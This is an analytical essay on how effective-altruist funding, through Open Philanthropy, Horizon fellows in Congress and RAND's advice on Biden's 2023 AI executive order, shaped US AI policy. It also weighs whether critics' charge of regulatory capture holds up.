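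Even the Senate's records were incomplete. POGO examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14 per cent did not give the source of the money. It also checked the forms against an alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has helped place scientists in government since 1973. Only 30 per cent of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms on file. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to go to an office on Capitol Hill.

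People who knew the system had already asked for more disclosure. POGO's *Congress* (2016), an open letter from the watchdog and five other groups, urged the House to require disclosure of the source and rate of fellows' pay. Travis Moore, who founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, went further in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), proposing a public register of fellows that would list the amount of funding, the office, any pass-through organisation and the "original source of those funds". With such a register, Brendan Bordelon could have looked up much of what he reported in October, and Horizon's defenders could have pointed out that this information was public.

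### How Horizon compares with other programmes

Outside organisations had placed fellows in Congress for decades before Horizon existed. The American Political Science Association's congressional fellowship has also taken staff from federal agencies since the 1960s, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*. AAAS works with more than 30 partner organisations, which choose and pay their own fellows. Its incomplete directory lists 106 placements in the House and 230 in the Senate between 2008 and 2018. Horizon had placed 15 fellows in congressional offices by the time of the Examiner's 2025 article. POGO itself ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019.

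Industry had also funded congressional fellows before. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018 with sponsors that included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows correctly named the institute as their source of pay on the Senate forms, which did not list these sponsors. Some AAAS fellows had caused more confusion by naming AAAS when a partner organisation was paying them.

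The closest comparison in AI is a group of AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Congress in 2023. Politico later reported that the group had support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The report is second-hand here, and the companies' money does not show that any fellow favoured them. But the AAAS arrangement is a clearer conflict of interest than Horizon's, because all five companies sold AI systems or the hardware to run them and would have been subject to whatever Congress passed. Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress fits the AAAS fellows better than Horizon's.

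TechCongress is a tougher comparison for Horizon. According to its *About Us*, it has sent 130 technologists to Congress since 2016, with equal numbers going to Republican and Democratic offices in recent years. It says it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, lets no single funder supply more than a quarter of its budget, and gives funders no influence over whom it selects or where they go. These are the programme's own claims, and it does not name its funders alongside them. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021) records grants of $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022 from the Knight Foundation, which is known mainly for supporting journalism.

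Horizon almost certainly could not have met the 25 per cent limit in its early years. Open Philanthropy supplied its seed money, and Good Ventures gave it far more in 2023 than it had spent in its first independent year. A programme that gets most of its money from one foundation could close after a disagreement with it, even if the foundation never asks for anything, whereas a programme with four or more substantial donors can risk annoying one of them.

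The two programmes also started with different selection criteria. TechCongress tries to avoid candidates with "narrow interests, policy objectives, or agendas". In 2021, Open Philanthropy was looking for people whose interests and priorities matched its own. Horizon no longer states that requirement, but it still attracts applicants through the movement. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, puts the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". Such a listing affects who hears about the fellowship, but it is not evidence of who gets selected.

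Congress had so little technical expertise that even a small programme was valuable. Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. When he worked for Representative Henry Waxman in 2013 and needed to understand a cybersecurity bill, he could find no one on Capitol Hill to explain it, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. His story is the best practical argument for outside-funded fellows, because without them an office may have to rely on a lobbyist's explanation. The same shortage means that a handful of AI specialists could have had far more influence in 2023 than their numbers suggest.

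Horizon's practice of placing fellows paid by outsiders was common, and its programme was much smaller than AAAS's. Horizon was unusual because it depended on one donor and grew out of a programme that had selected people partly for agreeing with that donor.

### Whether the fellows steered policy

Stretton made a stronger objection in his earlier testimony than in his remark about industry staff. He supports congressional fellowships, which he thinks can help understaffed offices, but he wrote that they harm Congress when someone funds them "with the intent of pushing a particular policy perspective". This objection would apply even to a foundation with no commercial interest. Open Philanthropy's 2021 recruitment language gives it some support, though wanting like-minded people in government is not quite the same as wanting them to push a policy while they serve.

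Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". If that is true, Horizon does not tell fellows what to advise, and no one has produced evidence that it does. The statement is a weaker answer to complaints about how Horizon selects fellows. A host can set the task and still depend on the fellow's judgement about which risks are serious and which rules would work. An office that took on a fellow because none of its staff understood AI would have trouble noticing bias in the advice.

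Followed strictly, however, Stretton's remedy would leave Horizon with little to offer. If fellows had to avoid every policy that interests their funder, an AI specialist funded by Open Philanthropy could not work on AI. Stretton anticipated the question of why anyone would want such an expert. He answered that fellowships exist to educate fellows and that Congress should hire its own experts with public money. His position is consistent, but Congress had not provided the money, and few senators would have accepted an AI adviser who could not work on AI.

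POGO's fellowship had safeguards that Horizon could copy more easily. It published each fellow's stipend and host office, and limited its conversations with fellows to employment matters. It also asked finalists about their outside affiliations, and some fellows had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. Stretton reported that none of this was an undue burden. Limiting contact would matter more for Horizon than for most sponsors, because its fellows join a community that Horizon encourages to stay in touch.

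The programme's nine Republican and six Democratic placements are good evidence that it didn't serve one party. They don't help much in judging whether it steered policy, because concern about catastrophic risk isn't a party position, and anyone trying to spread it through Congress would want fellows on both sides. The fellows' published essays are more useful. According to the Examiner, some argue against overly burdensome regulation and apocalyptic views of AI. Fellows who publish such views under their own names are unlikely to be following a common script, though a few dissenting essays don't show what the other fellows advised in private.

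Horizon itself provides the strongest evidence that fellows worked on subjects close to the movement's concerns. Its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls". A second fellow was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers those controls, and studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip sales to China, but so do many national security officials, and a fellow at the bureau would be expected to work on export controls.

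The Examiner's most suggestive example is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office had written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

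A bill could have followed a fellow's placement even if the fellow had made no difference. Hosts choose their fellows, so a senator who already planned to legislate on chips would have good reason to pick someone who understood them. Banks could also have reached his position through ordinary hawkishness about China. Horizon sends fellows to offices that are active on technology, where AI bills are common, so it would be surprising if none of 15 such placements were followed by a bill that an effective altruist might like. Finding an effect would require comparing these offices with similar ones that had no fellow, or tracing a particular provision back to a fellow's draft, and the Examiner did neither.

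POGO found much more than this in an earlier case and still drew a cautious conclusion. In 2016 a fellow paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society worked for the Senate energy committee on a large energy bill. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of the bill, and it publicly endorsed the bill. The fellow wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on the bill and several amendments, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when it passed the Senate. POGO called this an apparent conflict of interest and an apparent violation of Senate rules, but said explicitly that it was not claiming the society had deliberately used its fellow to manipulate the legislation.

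There is no public evidence that the fellow worked on the GAIN AI Act, or that Horizon or a donor wanted them to. Banks's silence does not establish that the fellow stayed out of it, either. Drafts and emails from his office might answer the question, but the Freedom of Information Act, which produced the records of Buchanan's pay, does not apply to Congress.

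## December 2023: the report on RAND and the executive order

Two months after his story on the fellows, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND staff had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The headline, as Senator Ted Cruz later cited it, was "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order". The October story had left open whether anyone paid with Open Philanthropy's money had changed a policy. The December story was about a finished policy, and RAND did not deny contributing to it.

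RAND has done research for the US government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres. Its chief executive was Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee that he had also served on the National Security Commission on AI. Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist at the centre of the story, had worked at the intelligence research agency that Matheny once ran, and then at the White House science office and the National Security Council. Both men had recently left the Biden White House, which was now preparing the order.

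### What Politico reported

The most useful second-hand account is a hostile letter that Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, sent to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz demanded an explanation of RAND's part in the order, and the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the letter. According to Cruz, Politico had reported that RAND's senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz put only the word "substantial" in quotation marks in this passage.

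Some retellings went further. Within a day of the story, the technology news site DailyAI wrote in *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) that RAND's work extended to "drafting the final documents". That is a much larger role than supplying drafts to officials, who can rewrite or discard them. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, wrote only that the order mirrored some of RAND's recommendations, though at one point it seems to mistake RAND for a tech company.

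At an internal meeting in October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected from the White House the following week. Cruz seems to be describing the same remarks when he tells Matheny that he "openly admitted" RAND had assisted in drafting the order. But "informed" is a weaker claim than helping to draft, and a chief executive speaking to his staff has some reason to overstate how much their work mattered.

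Politico reported that some RAND employees had objected at an internal meeting to the organisation's connection with effective altruism. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* cites Politico's reporting that RAND had become increasingly entwined with the movement. The complaints deserve more weight than most outside criticism because the employees knew how RAND normally works and had little to gain by complaining. They are evidence of concern about RAND's independence, but they don't establish that anyone altered a finding or wrote a provision to please a donor.

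The story also connected RAND with AI companies. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Two Horizon fellows worked at RAND, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board or, according to the Examiner, its advisory board.

Anthropic has since said that Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, so Cruz was out of date when he described Matheny as a member in September 2024. But Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND staff were advising on rules that were likely to apply to Anthropic's next large models. Trustees hold no financial stake in the company, so he did not stand to profit. Even if his advice was excellent, he was in an awkward position, because he had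 a responsibility to Anthropic while his staff were helping the government decide what the company would have to report.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND

Politico's figure of more than $15 million for Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 is sound. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October, which followed another in April. Cruz puts the year's total at $16 million, so the April gift must have been about $5.5 million.

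The larger gift came in the month when Biden signed the order, so that gift could have paid for little or none of the work on the order. If Open Philanthropy's money supported the drafting, most of that money probably came from the April gift. But the two gifts together show how much the foundation was willing to invest in RAND at the time, and RAND's managers may well have known in the summer that more was coming.

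Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who had included licensing in his list of policy ideas that April, recommended the October gift, which Matheny could spend as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. DailyAI's description of the year's grants as earmarked for AI and biosecurity is therefore too narrow, although the foundation categorised the October gift under risks from advanced AI.

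A gift that the chief executive can spend at his discretion gives the donor less control than a grant for a named project, because the donor cannot refuse to pay for a report it dislikes. But Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. It had already funded CSET, which he had founded, and could predict roughly how he would use the money. Choosing a leader and letting him decide what to study is a reasonable way to fund research, but it also makes the fact that the donor gave no instructions less reassuring than it sounds.

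The funding continued after the controversy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) lists $2.5 million in May 2025 for a similar set of programmes. Sometime after July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Alstott apparently directed that centre, judging by the title Cruz gives him.

RAND has a policy of disclosing who pays for its published research. However, Alstott's 2023 testimony to the Senate names no funder and carries a note that testimony "is not a research publication". It mentions that he worked for a nonpartisan nonprofit and had served in the White House, but not that RAND had taken several million dollars that spring from a foundation with a strong interest in his subject.

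### RAND's replies

In December 2023 DailyAI, citing Politico, reported that RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, defended RAND in general terms, saying it conducts research on important topics and shares it with policymakers. In Cruz's paraphrase, a spokesperson also said RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Cruz thought this was an attempt to minimise RAND's role, but it is quite a large admission, because making the initial recommendation for a rule involves more than checking its wording.

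RAND responded again in 2025, for the Fox News Digital article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, which George magazine's website reposted. A RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request.

The statement does not contradict what Matheny told his staff in 2023, because he could have taken credit for RAND's analyses without writing any of them or speaking to the White House about the order. But it denies only that Matheny was personally involved, and it confirms that his researchers took part. Matheny also decided how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, so his lack of a role in the order doesn't rule out a connection between the order and that money.

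The spokesperson also told Fox that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND looks at AI. In his testimony, Alstott mostly kept to national security, above all the danger that AI could help a lone attacker start a pandemic. Effective altruists had also been trying for years to prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic that kills millions. But a biosecurity expert who had never heard of the movement could have the same worry, so it is hard to tell from the content of RAND's advice where it came from.

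### What Section 4 required

The order's most contested rules, the reporting requirements, are in subsection 4.2. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

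The rules applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to be very capable at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to reach that level. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

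A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its training plans and how it was protecting the training from attack. It had to report who owned the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would have to copy to steal the model, and how it protected them. It also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what it had done about the results.

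The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests within 270 days. Until it did so, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

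Commerce could set its own technical thresholds. Until it did, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23, a thousand times fewer. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with very fast internal connections. Running at that capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. A cluster therefore became reportable at about the size needed to train a reportable model in a few weeks.

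Biden used another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to regulate American cloud companies' dealings with foreign customers. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring the companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to check their foreign customers' names, payment details and internet addresses.

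These rules did not require a company to get permission, so a developer could report an alarming test result to Commerce and release the model anyway. The order was much weaker than the licensing that Sam Altman, Muehlhauser and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed earlier in the year.

### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Cruz argued that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He was referring to Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists two other witnesses: Gregory Allen, who directed a centre on AI and advanced technologies, and Dewey Murdick, the executive director of CSET. Two of the three witnesses came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

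*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) makes six recommendations that are specific enough to check. Four are about AI, and two are about gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, which someone could use to obtain a dangerous virus.

| Recommendation to the Senate | Executive order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Require clusters that could train powerful AI, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, to be reported and secured, with identity checks on anyone doing a very large computation | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, and their foreign resellers check identities. No general duty to secure a cluster | Partial |
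| Require developers to keep powerful models secure during and after training, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report what they do to protect training and weights | Partial |
| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report their own test results, and the Energy Department builds evaluation tools. No independent assessment and no power to hold a model back | Absent |
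| A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | An advisory board with experts from industry and government, but no general safe harbour for developers | Absent |
| Identity checks on customers for gene synthesis services and machines | A screening framework that includes customer checks. Agencies that fund life-science research make it a condition of their money | Partial |
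| Compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework sets screening standards, with the same funding condition. No length threshold in the order | Partial |

The White House adopted none of the six recommendations in full, so Cruz's claim is wrong if he meant that it adopted them all. If "captures" means only that the order dealt with the same subjects, he is right about five, including testing, which appears in the order in a weaker form. The order does not include the sixth, the safe harbour.

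In each case, Alstott proposed a duty to act, and the order instead required reporting or set a condition on federal money. He wanted companies to secure their models and outsiders to assess them, while the order required companies to describe their security and pass on their own assessments. On gene synthesis, he proposed rules for the whole industry, but the order relied on the government's power as a funder.

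Legal limits may explain much of the gap between Alstott's testimony and the order. A president can use existing statutes to collect information and attach conditions to grants, but would need Congress to create a regulator that approves AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, as Alstott had put it. A president also could not easily promise companies protection from lawsuits in return for sharing their problems. The identity checks covered only foreign customers because the emergency powers Biden used deal with foreign threats. Officials may have taken as much of Alstott's advice as they thought the law allowed, so the gap doesn't show that they disagreed with him.

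The strongest sign of a common origin is the figure of 10^26 operations, which Alstott suggested in September and Biden adopted in October. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used to train a model. Contact between the drafters, which RAND has admitted, is the likelier explanation for so close a match, though someone looking for a round number just above existing models could have chosen it independently.

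The thresholds for clusters match less well. The White House set its threshold at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the theoretical capacity of 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips of 2023, depending on the type of operation counted. Alstott had suggested more than 10,000 chips, so the White House exempted some clusters that he would have covered.

Comparing the order with the testimony tests Cruz's claim, but tests Politico's only indirectly. Alstott testified in his own name, and his recommendations were for Congress. The material RAND sent the White House may have been different and may already have contained the order's weaker wording. Biden signed the order less than six weeks after the hearing, so it must have been well advanced when Alstott testified. If he was already helping with it, some of his testimony may reflect what he knew the White House was planning.

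Alstott's ideas on AI are easier to trace in Congress. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard him testify, proposed a framework for extreme AI risks with Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. In their letter, which Reed's office (2024) published, the senators cite Alstott's testimony and call for reports on large purchases of computing hardware, vetting of customers, cybersecurity standards and an evaluation before a model's release, with a federal body deciding whether to license the model. They summarise the order's reporting rules accurately and say that Congress should consider a permanent framework. Part of their aim was to make rules like the order's permanent, but they also wanted compulsory cybersecurity standards and evaluation before release, which Alstott had asked for and the order had left out.

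Fox News made a much looser comparison. It quoted the order's line that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks" as an example of an effective altruist goal, though almost any regulator could have written it.

### Earlier sources of the same ideas

Several of the provisions had a history independent of RAND. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, named three of the order's precursors: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies.

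The commitments are the most important of these for the reporting requirements. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and protect unreleased weights. They agreed to focus their tests particularly on biological and other weapons, cyber attacks, the use of tools, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order's temporary list of test results covers the same four subjects in the same sequence. Alstott did not mention models that use tools or copy themselves in his testimony. Whoever drafted the list was probably working from the companies' promises, which were made two months before the testimony.

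The companies had also promised to test for bias and discrimination, but the order's list omits this. Critics who thought the focus on catastrophe was pushing aside current harms could fairly point to the omission. The reason may have been legal, since collecting data on biased outputs would have been harder to justify under a law about national defence.

Biden's checks on cloud customers also built on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Trump wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers so that hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. Biden's order extended the checks to AI training and to resellers abroad. Alstott's proposal to check all customers went further than either order.

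Much of the rest of Section 4 gave agencies work similar to what they were already doing. NIST was to adapt its existing framework to generative AI and write testing guidelines. Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a law firm's guide to the order, shows NIST working with the Energy and Homeland Security departments on this. Outside experts could influence such a task, but it would be odd to credit them with putting it on the agenda.

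Reporting requirements for advanced models had also appeared in academic work. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. This makes it less likely that RAND invented the idea. But it does little to ease concerns about Open Philanthropy, because an official who consulted this literature instead of RAND would still have encountered work linked to some of the same donors and firms. The foundation also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked, and some of his co-authors worked at AI companies.

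Officials had a wider choice of sources on the danger from biological and cyber weapons. The four senators cite many, including the Pentagon's biodefence review of August 2023 and September testimony by a deputy energy secretary and a scientist at a national laboratory, all from before the order. They also cite the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI. Matheny had been a member of that commission and Eric Schmidt its chairman, an example of how seemingly independent sources often shared people in Washington's small AI policy world.

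### The rest of the order

The reporting requirements for models and clusters, including the thresholds, take up about one of the 36 pages of Biden's order in the Federal Register. Safety and security is one of the order's eight principles for AI policy. The others are innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

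Biden wrote that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and called for evaluations and regulation to prevent it. He asked that workers have a say through collective bargaining, and warned against using AI to watch them excessively or make their jobs worse. He treated immigration as part of innovation, and wanted the government to attract foreign AI talent "not just to study, but to stay". Agencies were to hire and train people who understood AI and make sure that their own systems respected rights. RAND's known contribution was mainly to a different part of the order.

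The claim that effective altruists, or RAND, wrote Biden's AI order is badly misleading about the document as a whole. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in CSET's database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. CSET's funding is no reason to doubt this classification, because most of the order consists of instructions to federal departments.

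Page counts don't show how binding each provision was, however. The reporting requirements were among the few parts of the order that bound private companies directly. A developer above the threshold had to file a report, whereas an agency told to consider discrimination in its guidance might not write anything useful. Someone concerned mainly with current harms could therefore find them discussed on many of the order's 36 pages and still complain that Biden had used his firmest legal power on the risks that most interested Open Philanthropy. The complaint has some force, but the rule mostly made companies disclose information to a government that could not act on it without some other law. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

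### Technical help and setting the agenda

An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks that Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND had become an "influence operation" by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions". In the researcher's view, it would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped the administration draft and carry out its own priorities.

The distinction is sensible, but it is harder to apply than the researcher implied. If White House officials had already decided to make companies report large training runs and asked Alstott where to set the threshold, his answer of 10^26 would have been technical help. If they had instead asked what the government should do about AI and biological weapons, and he had proposed reporting requirements they had not considered, RAND would have shaped the agenda. RAND could truthfully describe both as expertise it provided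 at the request of policymakers, so its 2025 statement does not answer the researcher's point.

The spokesperson's reported reference to "initial recommendations" fits better with RAND suggesting provisions than with RAND only supplying details for them. So does the amount of text, if Politico was right to call the drafts substantial. But the companies' commitments show that by July 2023 the White House was already interested in testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Making these commitments partly compulsory was an obvious next step that officials could have thought of themselves. Most likely RAND did both, suggesting some provisions and supplying details for others.

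"Influence operation" is also an unfortunate phrase, because it usually describes covert propaganda by a foreign state, whereas Alstott set out his views publicly, under his own name, before the order appeared. Governments often ask think tanks for recommendations, and RAND exists largely to provide them, so there was nothing improper about a RAND scientist having an idea before the government did. The fair complaint is that readers of the order had no way to know that RAND had helped with it, or that RAND had a large donor with firm opinions on the subject.

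It is unclear how much that donor mattered, since Matheny had held his views for years. In a 2017 speech quoted by Fox News, he urged an effective altruist audience to take government posts, where even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working for think tanks and contractors that advise agencies. A former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since followed this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that he wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and believed in a wide range of views.

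The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists to influence government. It also makes it less likely that RAND changed its advice because Open Philanthropy funded it, since Matheny did not need the foundation to persuade him that AI could be dangerous. The foundation's gifts would have helped by letting him hire more people and give them time to work on the subject, so that RAND had detailed proposals ready when the White House wanted some.

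Personal connections may have mattered as much. Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan into the White House, where Buchanan was still working on AI policy in 2023. Alstott had also worked in the White House. Officials preparing an order in a hurry tend to call people they know, and they would probably have called Matheny and Alstott even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND. But Matheny and Buchanan had worked together at CSET, which existed because of the foundation.

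To find out who proposed what, a historian would need RAND's dated drafts, the requests that preceded them, and the White House's edits. To judge RAND's share, it would also help to know which other outsiders submitted text, since AI companies, civil rights groups and unions all had reasons to try. RAND is a private organisation and does not have to release its files under the Freedom of Information Act. White House records generally become open to requests under that law five years after a president leaves office, which means January 2030 for Biden's.

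## Late 2023: the argument that EA had captured AI policy

By the end of 2023, critics could combine the stories about fellows and about RAND and conclude that effective altruists had captured American AI policy. People often use "capture" as a rude word for influence, but political scientists and economists have studied it for decades, and some of them set a high standard for proving it.

### What capture means and how to prove it

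Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" partly as shorthand, since unions or activists who value some outcome more than the public does could also capture a regulator. A foundation worried about human extinction could therefore, in principle, capture one without making any money from it.

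On their account, anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest specifically enough for someone else to dispute the definition, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the special interest. The accuser also needs evidence that the interest group intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing who benefited from a regulation is not enough to prove capture. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 article shaped the modern theory, thought you could work out a regulation's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss disagree, citing the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

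They are also wary of revealing quotations. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Olney was only making a prediction. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for fellows who shared its priorities and Jason Matheny's 2017 speech urging effective altruists to work in government are similar evidence, since they show what people hoped would happen.

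The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Effective altruists' influence would easily fit that definition, but so would a civil rights group's success in persuading the White House to mention discrimination in the executive order.

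The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the laws Congress has passed as one possible measure of it. In 2023 Congress had passed no law stating the purpose of regulating advanced AI. Experts didn't agree on a purpose either. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts named 14 different goals for regulation.

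### The four claims inside the charge

The charge of EA capture combines four claims: that a funded network coordinated its actions, that it changed what policymakers paid attention to, that it changed what they enacted, and that AI companies allied with it benefited. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another.

Nobody disputes the funding. On coordination, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The Daily Caller News Foundation included that denial in its summary. Levine's statement may be accurate for the 2023 fellows, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 launch post. That post shows how the foundation meant to choose fellows, but it doesn't show that anyone directed their work.

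The claim about enacted policy depends almost entirely on the executive order, since Congress had passed no licensing law. RAND admitted contributing to the order, though the rules Biden adopted were weaker than those Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate.

Critics could drop the claim about companies and still allege capture by saying that a group of believers bent policy to serve their own cause. But they would then have to show that this was bad for the public, which depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. A fellow who persuades a senator to worry about AI is doing the public a service if it could kill millions of people, but is otherwise wasting the time of an office that has few experts to spare. A list of grants can't settle how dangerous AI is. I suspect the supposed benefit to AI companies became so important to the argument because it let people condemn the network without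 first deciding whether it was right about AI.

### Two versions of the charge

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for people concerned with current harms. She told Politico, as quoted in The New American, that Open Philanthropy's picture of AI was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She wanted policymakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright. She argued that starting from the wrong risks would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies, such as licensing.

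This complaint was older than the Politico stories. Earlier in 2023, a Nature editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. A Scientific American article accused the AI companies' own laboratories of drawing regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios" with their research reports. On this view, the AI companies are mainly to blame, and a foundation that takes extinction risk seriously is helping them, knowingly or not.

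Investors and open-source advocates complained instead that fear of catastrophe would produce rules that slowed innovation and protected the leading companies from competition. In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen drew on an old account of Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was sinful and bootleggers supported it because it was good for their business. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists and AI executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers.

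Wei and colleagues question how sincere some of these accusations of capture were. Their examples include statements by Andreessen and his firm, by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and by Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. All of them had business reasons to oppose strict rules. In 2023 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

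*Law Proofing the Future* makes a more scholarly version of the innovation argument. It argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate a fast-moving technology know they don't understand it, so they turn to people who do, most of whom work for the dominant companies. The warning is sensible, but given Travis Moore's story about asking a lobbyist to explain a cybersecurity bill, it is as much an argument for outside-funded fellows as against them.

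Both groups thought licensing would protect the largest AI companies and regarded the danger of extinction as speculative, but they disagreed about almost everything Congress should do instead. Raji wanted lawmakers to deal with harms that AI companies were already causing, which would probably mean new duties for those companies. Andreessen wanted the government to leave developers largely alone. He would probably have welcomed Congress passing nothing on privacy or bias, which Raji's side would have seen as a sign of capture.

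The two versions could both have been right if Congress had imposed a strict licence on the most advanced models and done nothing about AI already in use, but it did not adopt that combination. The result would have been too much regulation for Andreessen and too little for Raji.

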